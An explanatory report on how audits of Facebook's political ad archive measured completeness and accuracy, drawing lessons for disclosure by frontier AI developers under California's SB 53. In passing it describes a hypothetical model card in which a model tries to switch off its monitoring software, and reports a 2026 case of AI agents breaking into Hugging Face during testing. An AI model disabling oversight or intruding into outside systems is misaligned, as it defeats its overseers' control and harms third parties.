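# What audits of platform ad archives and transparency reports show about disclosure by frontier AI developers

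## How companies came to report on themselves, and how such reports are tested

Self-reported disclosure is information that a company selects, compiles and publishes about itself. Large online platforms began to disclose their political advertising in this way in 2018. In 2023 several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Both industries started voluntarily and under political pressure, and legislators later made parts of the practice mandatory. Outsiders have repeatedly tested the platforms' longer record, often quantitatively, so it offers some guide to how far the public can rely on AI developers' disclosures.

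### What the companies publish

An ad archive is a public, searchable database in which a platform lists ads it has carried. Companies and laws also call it an ad library or an ad repository. In Facebook's launch announcement, *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, Leathern (2018) wrote that each entry would show the ad, a "Paid for by" line naming the funder, the campaign budget, and the age, location and gender of the people who saw the ad.

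A transparency report is a document that a company publishes periodically, with figures or statements about its own conduct. For example, a platform might report that it removed 2 million posts for hate speech in a quarter and found 95% of them before any user complained. These figures are invented, but reports commonly present figures in this form.

AI developers report on themselves in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out the risks a developer tests for, the thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model crosses one. A framework might include this hypothetical commitment: "We will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards." A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and reports its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A hypothetical card might report that the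 model tried to switch off the software monitoring it in 4 of 200 simulated office tasks.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's AI safety law SB 53, also uses the term "transparency report", but for the document that a developer must publish with each new frontier model. A system card satisfies the requirement if it contains the listed information, including the release date, intended uses and, for the largest developers, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

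### Why platforms opened archives in 2018

American broadcasters must report political ad purchases to the Federal Communications Commission. Online platforms had no such duty in 2018 and still had none two years later, as Democracy Fund's *How Political Ad Transparency Can Help Fix Democracy’s Cybersecurity Problem* (2020) pointed out. Facebook had helped bring this about by using "a creative legal strategy" to open a loophole in the disclosure rules, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook’s battle to kill the Honest Ads Act*.

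The gap mattered more online than it would have on television. Anyone can see a television ad, including the sponsor's opponents, but a platform shows a targeted ad only to the people the advertiser selects, so nobody else can object to it or check who paid. After the 2016 US presidential election, investigators learned that Russian entities, including the Internet Research Agency, had bought ads on Facebook without declaring who they were. Facebook handed over only selected data, and only long afterwards.

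On October 19, 2017, three US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to keep "a complete record of any request to purchase" a qualifying political ad and to publish it in machine-readable form. Within days Facebook announced an archive that would largely meet these requirements. It opened in May 2018, and Google and Twitter followed the same year. In *Platform ad archives*, a legal and policy analysis from the University of Amsterdam, Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019) read these steps as an attempt to stave off binding rules, since the platforms had no immediate commercial reason to open their ad business to inspection. A California Law Review article, *Regulating the “Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History”*, likewise linked the new policies to "the specter of regulation".

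The timing supports that reading but doesn't establish the motive. In March 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that he supported most of the bill and that the company would carry out most of it even though it seemed unlikely to pass. It had still not passed in 2023, when senators reintroduced it, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Klobuchar, Graham Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Transparency and Accountability* (2023).

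No US federal statute set the terms of disclosure, so each platform wrote its own. Facebook counted ads about any national legislative issue as political, and *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) judged its policy the most inclusive of the three platforms' policies. Facebook also chose to keep each ad for seven years, so the first entries began to leave the archive in May 2025. Binding rules came from other jurisdictions, beginning with Canada in December 2018.

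### From White House promises to state law

The sequence in AI began on July 21, 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises at the White House. One promise in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) was to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported that officials presented the promises as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, from the privacy group EPIC, found no method in the announcement for holding the companies to their word.

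Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill then before it, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). California already had SB 53, which its governor signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. New York, then considering its own bill, has since enacted one that applies from January 2027.

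A statute followed the first AI promises within about two years, while the Honest Ads Act was still not law more than five years after its introduction. But to meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

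### Completeness, and why it needs a reference population

Completeness is the share of what a company should have disclosed that it did disclose. Calculating it requires knowing the reference population, which is the full set of items that belonged in the report, such as every political ad a platform carried or every serious incident at an AI developer.

A hypothetical example shows why. In one month, a platform carried 1,000 political ads, of which advertisers declared 300. The platform's software and reviewers flagged another 200 unlabelled ads as political. Only 100 of these were political; the rest were ads such as a charity's appeal for winter coats. Nobody labelled the other 600 political ads.

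| Ads in the invented month | Political | Not political | In the archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared (the advertiser labelled them) | 300 | 0 | Yes |
| Flagged (the platform labelled them) | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Missed (neither labelled them) | 600 | – | No |

The archive therefore holds 500 entries, of which 400 are political. The platform carried 1,000 political ads, so the archive is 40% complete. A researcher who has only the archive can examine all 500 entries and establish that 400 belong there, but she cannot tell how complete the archive is. She would find the same 500 entries if the platform had carried 400 political ads in total, which would make the archive 100% complete, or 40,000, which would make it 1% complete.

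The platform could truthfully announce that advertisers had declared 75% of the political ads in its archive (300 out of 400), even though they had declared only 30% of all the political ads it carried.

Two standard measures describe how well a system picks things out:

- Precision = items rightly flagged ÷ all items flagged
- Recall = items rightly flagged ÷ all items that should have been flagged

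For the archive as a whole, precision is 400/500, or 80%, and recall, another name for completeness, is 400/1,000, or 40%. The platform's own detection does much worse. It flagged 200 ads and was right about 100, a precision of 50%. It found only 100 of the 700 undeclared political ads, a recall of about 14%. The archive scores higher because honest advertisers did most of the labelling. Detection exists to catch advertisers with something to hide, so the 14% is a better indicator of the risk of undisclosed influence than the 40%.

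Outsiders rarely get the full list of ads a platform has run, so they collect a sample of ads that real users see and look for them in the archive. If they collect 200 political ads and find 80, they can estimate that the archive is 40% complete without knowing how many ads ran in total. Mozilla's *X's transparency tools 'an utter disappointment'* (2024) reported that Mozilla and the research company CheckFirst ran this kind of check on the archives that European law requires of 11 large technology companies, and found many ads missing.

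Such estimates depend on the sample, and volunteers who share the ads they see may not resemble other users. They also depend on the definition of "political", since researchers who define it differently will count different ads as missing. Timing matters too, because Facebook shows ads that it does not class as political only while they run (*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, 2024). A political ad that the platform failed to recognise therefore disappears from public view when the campaign ends.

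Disclosures by AI developers are harder to check, because much of what they might disclose happens inside the company, where volunteers can't see it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. California sued OpenAI that November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI responded publicly that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

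No court has yet tested these allegations. Even a complete list of known incidents would not be a full reference population, because a developer cannot list incidents it has not noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

### Accuracy and enforceability

Accuracy is whether the items a company disclosed are true and correctly labelled. An archive could list every political ad and still mislead its readers if it attributed an ad to "Citizens for Better Roads" when a paving company had paid for it. An auditor could find missing ads by comparing the archive with a list of all the ads, but would need payment records or a company register to find a false name.

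A disclosure requirement is enforceable if someone can detect a failure to disclose and impose a consequence that changes behaviour. A regulator that can impose large fines achieves little if it never learns of the omission, and a researcher who documents the omission may have no sanction except publicity. Leerssen and colleagues saw value in publicity as well as litigation, because the mere possibility of exposure can deter misconduct, but they cautioned that archives depend on capable and motivated people to use them.

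Commercial incentives often discourage platforms from policing political ads. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who studied Facebook's archive, compared political ads with spam. A bank that fights spam pleases its customers and profits. Policing political ads serves a platform's long-term interest in being a good citizen, but in the short term the platform earns money from the tools that bad actors exploit.

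### Who does the checking

An independent audit is a test by people whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), which presented an independent auditing system for political ads on Facebook, lists French and Brazilian research agencies and the Data Transparency Lab as its funders. In a paid audit, the company hires the firm that assesses it, either by choice or because the law requires it. Companies and legislators often call paid audits "independent" too, so it is useful to check who chose and paid the auditor.

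Each arrangement has a weakness. Outside researchers can publish what they like, but they can use only the data they can reach. Facebook, for example, at one point cut off the New York University team's automated collection from its archive. A hired firm can see internal records, but it has an incentive to keep its client happy. SB 53 largely leaves the choice of arrangement to developers. The largest must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the section that requires this has no rule on who chooses or pays those third parties.

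### How a voluntary promise can become binding

Companies make mandated disclosures because a law specifies what they must publish, and voluntary disclosures by their own decision, which they can reverse. The two categories can overlap, because a company that makes a public promise can acquire a legal duty in two ways.

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public, even when they had no duty to speak. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. Florida had brought a deceptive-practices case in June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led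 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Such cases don't require an AI statute, but they do require a statement specific enough for a court to find it misleading, so a company that has said little is harder to hold liable.

The other is a statute that holds a company to its own published policy. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and "comply with" it. It also forbids materially false statements about that compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore be breaking the law. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of this within weeks of the law taking effect, and the company disputed it, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The developer still writes the framework that the state will judge it against. The statute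 lists ten topics that a framework must address but lets the company set the thresholds, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep them vague.

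## Facebook's political ad archive: two audits of what was missing and mislabelled

Two groups of researchers have audited Facebook's archive of political ads, the Ad Library, in detail. Laura Edelson and two colleagues at New York University studied the archive's first year, looking mainly at whether entries named the people who had paid for the ads. A larger group from New York University and KU Leuven in Belgium later estimated how many political ads were missing from the archive around the 2020 US election.

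### How an ad enters the archive

Advertisers must confirm their identity and location before running political ads on Facebook or Instagram. For each ad, they tick a box declaring it political and supply the "Paid for by" line. Facebook shows this line with the ad and archives both, giving only ranges for the ad's cost and the number of times people saw it.

The system depends on advertisers' honesty, so Facebook also reviews undeclared ads, mostly with software and sometimes with human reviewers. If Facebook catches an undeclared political ad before it runs, the company rejects it and the public never learns of the attempt. If Facebook catches the ad after people have seen it, the company takes it down and archives it with a note that it "ran without a disclaimer". Readers of the archive can then see the ad but not who paid for it.

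A political ad that nobody labels appears only in the archive's public web portal, which lists every ad currently running, and disappears when it stops running. Facebook sometimes labels and archives such an ad afterwards. Otherwise, no public record remains unless somebody saved the ad.

The method has changed little. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, describes the same mix of self-reporting, software and manual checks at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta also re-reviews ads every month and reclassifies some, so the archive's contents for a past month can change.

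### What counts as a political ad

Facebook's rules cover ads by or about candidates, parties and other political figures, ads about elections, ads that local law regulates as political, and ads about "social issues". It defines social issues as sensitive, heavily debated topics that may influence an election or relate to legislation. Advertisers must declare an ad on such a topic only if it seeks "to influence public opinion". Meta's guide for advertisers includes "Is socialism on the rise?" among its examples.

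This rule is hard to apply. A food bank, for example, might run an ad that reads, "No child in our county should go hungry. Give today." The food bank is asking for donations, but it is also taking a position on a subject that legislators debate. The food bank, a Facebook reviewer and a researcher could each apply the rule carefully and still disagree.

### The 2020 audit: who paid?

*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) covers the period from May 24, 2018, when Facebook began to enforce its rules, to June 1, 2019. Every advertiser on Facebook acts through a page, and Facebook publishes reports listing the pages with political ads. Each week, the researchers took this list and downloaded those pages' archived ads through the archive's API, an interface that lets software search it. They obtained 3.7 million US ads, on which advertisers had spent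 about $625 million.

More than half of the pages in the archive (54.6%) never named a payer for any of their political ads, and another 13.7% named one for only some. In total, 357,099 ads had no named payer. They made up almost a tenth of all ads and cost at least $37 million. Pages that never named a payer accounted for only 2.4% of all spending, so most of them were small advertisers. Edelson and colleagues attributed the failures partly to misunderstanding and partly to weak enforcement.

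Even a completed "Paid for by" line could be false, because Facebook did little in this period to check what advertisers wrote. After the researchers reported the problem to Facebook, a Vice reporter bought ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers, and Facebook ran them.

Three experts graded a random sample of 330 "Paid for by" lines against Facebook's rules on wording. They judged that 77% followed the rules and 20% contained extra information, such as a treasurer's name. Another 2% gave only an acronym for the payer, and 1% identified nobody (for example, "the admins"). The test covered only the form of the lines. Without payment records, the researchers could not check whether the lines were true.

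They did find an indirect way to catch some false names. They searched for groups of pages that ran identical or nearly identical ads without acknowledging any connection, then examined the pages, the ads and the websites behind them. Most groups had an innocent explanation. For example, state branches of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, ran the same ad under their own names.

Sixteen groups of pages appeared to be deliberately deceptive. Their pages posed as separate communities and named separate payers that did not appear to exist. One group of 23 pages included "Our Part Of Ohio", "Union Patriots" and "Gathering Together", which addressed Black women. Its ads cost an average of $23 each, and people in the Upper Midwest and Rust Belt saw them most often relative to population. The 16 groups spent over $4 million according to the paper's abstract, or $3.8 million according to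 its detailed breakdown, and were active for an average of 210 days. NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* (2020) says they ran 19,526 ads.

These ads were in the archive and carried payers' names, so an auditor who looked only for missing ads or missing names would not have flagged them. Edelson and colleagues acknowledged that an advertiser could evade the search by rewording each ad.

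Facebook also removed 7,817 ads that the researchers had already downloaded, despite its promise to keep political ads for seven years. It removed more than half of them because it had retroactively applied new exemptions for news publishers and for the archive's first weeks. It probably removed the others because advertisers disputed the political label. One of the researchers read 300 of the removed ads and found that 79% did not seem to belong in the archive, but some of the rest came from candidates for office.

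Facebook had also excluded other ads by mistake. The researchers noticed the gap by comparing the archive with Facebook's own summary reports. After they reported it, Facebook restored 46,210 of the ads, worth at least $7.4 million.

Edelson and colleagues recommended that Facebook verify what advertisers wrote instead of simply trusting them. Facebook had by then begun to vet the "Paid for by" lines. The audit did not measure how complete the archive was, because the API returned only ads that somebody had already labelled political.

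### The 2022 audit: finding the ads that nobody labelled

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, got around this limit by collecting ads from the web portal, which shows every running ad whether or not it has a label. They took their list of pages from Facebook's reports for 71 countries, so it included only pages that had recently run at least one ad with a political label. From July 9, 2020 to February 9, 2021, their software visited each page's listing about once a day and saved the ads. They checked each ad again 14 days after first finding it to see whether Facebook had since labelled it. The team collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, and 4.2 million of the ads had a political label.

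To test the labels, three of the authors read 600 randomly chosen US ads and judged them by Facebook's definition rather than their own. Advertisers had declared 300 of the ads, and Facebook had detected the other 300.

| The authors' verdict | 300 declared ads | 300 detected ads |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 275 | 65 |
| Not political | 10 | 166 |
| No agreement | 15 | 69 |

Advertisers' own labels were nearly always defensible, but most of the labels Facebook applied were wrong. Of the 166 ads that Facebook mislabelled, 73 promoted ordinary products or services and many others concerned COVID-19 or health. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a Las Vegas Ford dealership inviting people to look at new cars. Even people who had studied the definition disagreed about 69 ads. In some of these, the political element was incidental, such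 as a candidate's yard sign in a photograph of a house for sale.

Nobody could read nearly 30 million unlabelled ads, so to find the missed ones the team relied on Facebook's rule that any ad made by a political figure or organisation is political, whatever its content. From official registers, curated lists and the categories that pages choose for themselves, the team identified about 100,000 pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and similar groups. It counted an ad from one of these pages as missed if neither the page nor Facebook labelled it within 14 days, and found 116,963 such ads.

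### Why the archive was 97% complete and detection caught 22%

Facebook detected 72,678 undeclared ads within 14 days. The audit estimates that 40,191 of the labels were wrong and 32,487 were right, assuming that Facebook's error rate worldwide was the 55.3% found in the US sample.

| Ads that advertisers did not declare | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook labelled them political | 32,487 | 40,191 |
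| Facebook did not label them | 116,963 | not counted |

The standard measures follow from the table:

- Precision = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45
- Recall = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

Less than half of the undeclared ads that Facebook labelled as political were actually political, and it caught only about one in five of the undeclared political ads. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* combined the two kinds of error and reported that Facebook was wrong about 83% of the ads in the table.

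The same data also support a much more flattering figure. The archive held 4,191,361 of the ads that the team collected, and it lacked the 116,963 missed ones:

- Completeness = 4,191,361 ÷ (4,191,361 + 116,963) = 0.97

The archive therefore held about 97% of the known political ads. Excluding the ads that advertisers or Facebook had wrongly labelled political barely changes that percentage.

Both figures are correct, because they have different denominators. Advertisers had declared 4.12 million of the 4.19 million archived ads, so Facebook only had to file those. The 22% covers the ads that advertisers did not declare, which Facebook had to find itself. A historian studying what the main campaigns said in 2020 can rely on the 97%, but the 22% is more relevant to a voter worried about hidden influence.

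Meta's reply measured the errors against all political ads, not just undeclared ones. A spokesperson told NPR that the findings suggested "potential issues with less than 5 percent of all political ads", according to WXPR's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). That figure is correct, since the detected and missed ads together make up about 4.4% of the total. The spokesperson added that Meta disclosed more about political advertising than television, radio or any other digital ad platform. In the statement that NPR published, the company did not dispute the error rate among undeclared ads.

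The 97% also leaves out advertisers outside the sample. The researchers could only track pages that Facebook had listed, and Facebook lists a page only after someone labels one of its ads political. If a page ran 500 attack ads, declared none and was never caught, those ads would appear in neither the archive nor the 116,963. The sample also excluded news publishers that Facebook exempts and countries where declaration was voluntary. On sampled pages that weren't clearly political, such as those of charities and businesses, the researchers did not look for missed ads.

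The recall of 0.22 covers only ads that got past Facebook's initial review. Facebook said that between March 1 and Election Day it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. Outsiders can't tell how many of those were distinct political ads, since an advertiser can resubmit an ad until it passes. Facebook's whole screening process may therefore have caught a much larger share than 22%.

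In other respects the published figures favour Facebook. The precision calculation treats all 69 disputed ads as correct detections. Of the 231 detected ads on which the annotators agreed, only 65 were political, a precision of 28%. The recall calculation counts correct detections on every kind of page but counts missed ads only on clearly political pages. On those political pages, Facebook detected 6,010 of the 122,973 ads that advertisers had not declared, or 4.9%.

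### Which countries did worst

On US pages in political categories, 0.85% of ads had no label from either the advertiser or Facebook. The share was 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia. In Turkey, Portugal, France and Serbia, up to a quarter of the ads from such pages had no label. Le Pochat and colleagues suggested that Facebook's software handled some languages and political cultures poorly, but cautioned that elections and the prominence of particular pages could also explain some of the differences.

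Edelson told NPR that Facebook appeared to use lists of political keywords in the United States, where it wrongly labelled so many ads. She said the company had not invested in the knowledge of local politics that such lists would require in other countries.

These percentages are shares of all ads from political pages, though, so a country does well if its advertisers declare their ads, even if Facebook detects almost none of the undeclared ones. The US result seems to owe much to declarations. Across the wider set of clearly political US pages, Facebook detected only 416 of the 11,356 ads that advertisers failed to declare, or 3.7%, slightly below the worldwide figure of 4.9%. Better screening before launch may have kept other undeclared ads off US pages, but detection after launch was no better there than elsewhere.

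Facebook also failed to use information it already had. Candidates in Brazil's 2020 municipal elections gave Facebook tax numbers it could have matched with the electoral court's public list, but 1.57% of the ads from registered candidates and parties had no label.

### The political ad pause and the repeat violators

Facebook's suspension of political advertising in the United States around the 2020 election tested how well it could detect undeclared political ads. It accepted no new political ads in the final week of the campaign and ran none from November 4, 2020 until March 2021, except for a period in Georgia. Advertisers could not run ads they declared as political during the pause, so honest advertisers stopped and dishonest ones had a reason to leave their ads undeclared.

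Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election but ran 71,426 undeclared ads afterwards. They did not read every ad, but they considered the ads very likely to be political because of the pages' histories. One of the advertisers that ran undeclared ads during the pause was a sitting US senator who had sought the presidency and spent almost $10 million on ads.

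The pause also suggests that the count of 116,963 missed ads is conservative. Only 10,940 of those came from US pages, so the count probably excludes most of the 71,426 ads. The pages that ran those ads included sellers of T-shirts with political slogans and advocates of civil rights or environmental policies, whom the researchers had not classed as core political actors. Meta still uses such restrictions, and has announced limits on campaign ads for the week before the November 2026 midterm elections (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*).

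Advertisers whom Facebook caught rarely faced lasting consequences. The researchers followed the 75 pages with the most detected ads, and all of them kept advertising after Facebook took ads down. Twenty-two declared more of their ads after a detection, but the improvement was short-lived for 12 of them. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, declared almost none of their ads throughout. The remaining five declared their ads until the election but stopped when the pause began, and Facebook took down only 3% of their later ads.

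Deletion was rare as well. Of the 13,900 pages with detected ads, 458 (3.3%) later disappeared, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study. The median time to takedown was less than two days, but political ads often run for only a few days. The detected ads had already appeared on users' screens more than 2 billion times.

Compliance had nevertheless improved since the 2020 audit. Ads that Facebook caught after launch made up 9.7% of the archive in its first year and 1.7% in the later period. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure covers only the United States, while the later one covers 71 countries and counts only ads caught within 14 days. Edelson told NPR that the situation had become "somewhat better".

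### Five gaps and the proposed remedies

Le Pochat and colleagues traced the errors to five gaps and proposed a remedy for each.

| Gap | Recommendation to Facebook |
|---|---|
| Detection ignored obvious signals, such as a page that calls itself a political party | Monitor pages in political categories more strictly |
| Facebook often acted late, and repeat violators kept advertising | Restrict repeat violators, at least temporarily |
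| Results varied widely between countries | Adapt the rules with local institutions and require declarations worldwide |
| Advertisers and reviewers could not apply the definition consistently | Simplify the rules, keep them in one place and preserve old versions |
| Missed ads vanished, and mislabelled ones distorted the archive | Archive all ads, and explain which rule each detected ad broke and how Facebook decided |

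The first gap would be easy to close, but closing it would also make the problem harder to see. If Facebook automatically labelled every ad from self-described political pages, the count of missed ads would fall to zero, according to the audit. Disguised advertisers such as "Weekend Recipes" would still go unlabelled. An archive of all ads would help more with these advertisers, because outsiders could search for political content on any page, even after a campaign had ended.

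In an article republished by CEPA, a policy institute, Le Pochat and Edelson said Facebook's disclosure policies were good but meaningful only if the company enforced them. They wanted legislators to require transparency for all digital ads. *Mapping Compliance* (2025), a study of the European Union's election rules, still treated it as an open question how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable in enforcement.

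### Limits of the 2022 audit

The portal loaded at most 7,800 ads per visit, so the team missed many ads from the largest advertisers, even on pages it tracked. A comparison with the API showed that the team had missed about a million archived political ads, equal to a quarter of the number it had collected. Adding these would raise the 97% slightly, unless the team had also failed to collect a similar share of the political ads missing from the archive.

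Facebook labelled another 49,263 ads after the 14-day limit, most likely when they had already stopped running and the label could no longer warn anyone who saw them. Some of these ads may be among the 116,963, in which case the archive eventually recovered them.

The researchers hand-labelled only US ads, so the worldwide precision is an extrapolation. They also had to trust that the portal returned every running ad, which is harder to do now that Meta has removed scam ads from the searches that regulators ran. They collected the data with automated tools that Facebook's terms may prohibit, so the company could have cut off their access.

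### What later studies found about detection

Since August 2023, European law has required Meta to archive every ad aimed at people in the European Union, which gives researchers a fuller set of ads to search. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024), in *No Embargo In Sight*, examined 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. They hand-labelled more than 3,000 ads in 14 languages, trained a language model on them and used it to identify ads that met Meta's definition of political.

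Bouchaud and colleagues estimated that advertisers had failed to declare 66% of political ads and that Meta had labelled fewer than 5% of the undeclared ads. So only about 37% of political ads carried a political label, compared with 97% in the 2022 audit. Much of the gap is probably due to the sample, though the countries, dates and methods also differ. Bouchaud and colleagues searched the ads of every advertiser, including those who had never declared a political ad and whom Meta had never caught.

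The 66% figure is less certain than the finding about detection because political ads are so rare that small classification errors can distort it substantially. Bouchaud estimated that about 2% of the 30 million ads were political, according to CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe’s social networks*. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of the commercial ads, it would add some 294,000 false cases to roughly 600,000 political ads. However, the team resolved borderline cases in Meta's favour when labelling by hand.

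A simpler check gave a similar result, finding that Meta had labelled 16.3% of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron. The model's estimates of the detection rate ranged from 22.8% in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, to 3.9% in Hungary. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), a related study of 16 EU countries, estimated that Meta caught 7.7% of undeclared political ads and that more than 60% of the ads it did label fell outside its own guidelines. The 2022 audit, which identified missed ads by who placed them rather than by what they said, had put those figures at 4.9% and 55%. Because the two methods gave similar results, the low detection rates are unlikely to be a product of either method alone.

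Meta stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it blamed the EU's new political advertising regulation. As during the 2020 pause in the US, no advertiser could declare a political ad and run it, so enforcement depended entirely on detecting undeclared ads.

Meta's ban on political ads initially missed many obvious cases. In January 2026, 14 parliamentary candidates from Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, placed 181 ads, of which Meta classified as political and removed 19, or about 10%, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* (2026). University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 Dutch-language ads from early 2026 by hand and found that parties or local candidates had placed more than 500 of them. Fabio Votta, one of the researchers, noted in Dutch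 News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”* that these accounts can identify themselves as political parties. Four years earlier, Le Pochat and colleagues had urged Facebook to use this self-identification.

Meta did better against a conspicuous Hungarian campaign, but acted too late to limit it much. Between October 2025 and February 2026, a pro-government group ran 94 ads for AI-generated videos, many of which smeared the opposition leader. Krekó and Molnár report in *The Houdini Ads* that Meta eventually labelled 89 of the ads political, but only after the group had spent at least €148,000 on them. Meta was also inconsistent, classifying only 21 of 30 nearly identical versions of one ad as political.

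Faster detection did not solve the problem either, because Meta acted against ads and not against the people who placed them. Before Hungary's April 2026 election, one Facebook page ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) recorded that Meta classified all 121 as political and acted against individual ads, with an average response time of less than a day across all the ads Alliance4Europe monitored. In 96% of observed cases, the page's operators republished the same content on the day the previous ad ended or the day after, which kept the campaign running almost continuously for 50 days. In Cyprus, a candidate kept advertising after 19 violations, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation*.

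## Outside researchers' access to ad data, and what happened when it failed

Both audits of Facebook's archive depended on access that the company controlled, through the API or the web portal. Facebook could break either route by accident or close it deliberately, and researchers ran into both problems between 2019 and 2024. They could show that Facebook's data were wrong only when they had something to compare them with.

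### Faults in the 2019 archive interface

In March 2019, just before Facebook opened the API, the non-profit Mozilla and a group of researchers, including Edelson, set out five guidelines for a usable archive in Mozilla's *Facebook and Google* (2019). A month later, Mozilla's *Facebook’s Ad Archive API is Inadequate* compared the API with those guidelines.

| Guideline | Examples of what it required | Mozilla's verdict in April 2019 |
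|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive content | All political and issue ads, without preselected keywords | Failed: users had to search by keyword |
| Ad content and targeting | The ad, its cost, and the audience the advertiser chose and reached | Failed: no targeting or engagement data |
| Functions that help research | Unique ad identifiers, and bulk downloads of a day's ads in under two hours | Failed: no bulk downloads, and tight limits on searches |
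| Current and historical data | Ads available within 24 hours and for 10 years, with prompt repairs | Too early to judge, though Facebook promised seven years |
| Public access | Data that anyone can use and share | Too early to judge |

Mozilla's subtitle nonetheless counted the last two guidelines as met.

Mozilla was by then trying to download the European Union's political ads every day before the European Parliament elections, which ended on May 26. Mozilla's *Data Collection Log* (2019) records the attempt. Facebook allowed each user 200 requests an hour, or about 171 a day for each of the 28 member states. At that rate, one search for each of Germany's 1,380 candidates would have taken eight days, so Mozilla searched for full stops instead of meaningful keywords.

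Mozilla also tested the API without any outside record of the ads. It searched for the 1,000 most common English words and pooled the results, which came to 37,452 different ads. For each word, it checked whether the search had returned every pooled ad that contained the word. In 33% of cases, the search had not. For example, an ad reading "Vote for better schools" might appear in a search for "vote" but not in one for "schools".

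The pooled collection probably missed far less than a third of the ads, because each ad appeared in searches for 19 different words on average. But a researcher who searched for one topic could have missed a third of the relevant ads without knowing it. The test also could not detect ads that no search returned.

Other faults were easier to see. On May 4, one search covering all member states returned 6,449 ads, while separate searches of each country returned 130,936. The API also got stuck in loops, sending the same ads for hours. Mozilla first encountered this fault on April 16, and Facebook fixed it on May 16. Two days later, another fault that cut off searches partway through became widespread. Mozilla tried to download the ads 178 times that weekend, and every attempt failed. It could not update its collection again before the elections ended. On June 6, Facebook replied that it would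 not fix this fault. Facebook had also blocked some of Mozilla's reports of new faults, telling the researchers they had reported too many.

Google released its archive as a single dataset, and Mozilla downloaded full copies almost daily from May 11 without trouble. This shows that a large platform could deliver such data reliably, though not that Google's archive was complete.

French officials found that Facebook had removed 31% of the ads in the French archive in the week before the elections, including at least 11 that broke French electoral law, according to a New York Times report quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Broken Ad Archive Is Working as Intended*. When illegal ads are removed from an archive, regulators can't see the ads they most need to see.

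Publicity may have helped get the API repaired, but the accounts conflict. Edelson told BuzzFeed News that Facebook fixed the looping fault within a week of the July Times report. Mozilla dated that repair to May in its log, so she may have meant a different fault. In October, Mozilla acknowledged small improvements in *Facebook Is Still Failing at Ad Transparency (No Matter What They Claim)* (2019) but still called the API "fundamentally flawed".

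### The British ads that vanished before an election

On December 10, 2019, two days before Britain's general election, tens of thousands of British political ads disappeared from searches of Facebook's ad archive. Facebook never said how many were missing, but BuzzFeed News put the loss at some 74,000 ads, or 40% of the British total. The Financial Times compared the archive's totals and found a drop of about a third, from just under 180,000 ads on December 5 to fewer than 120,000, according to Fox Business' *Facebook under fire as political ads vanish from archive*.

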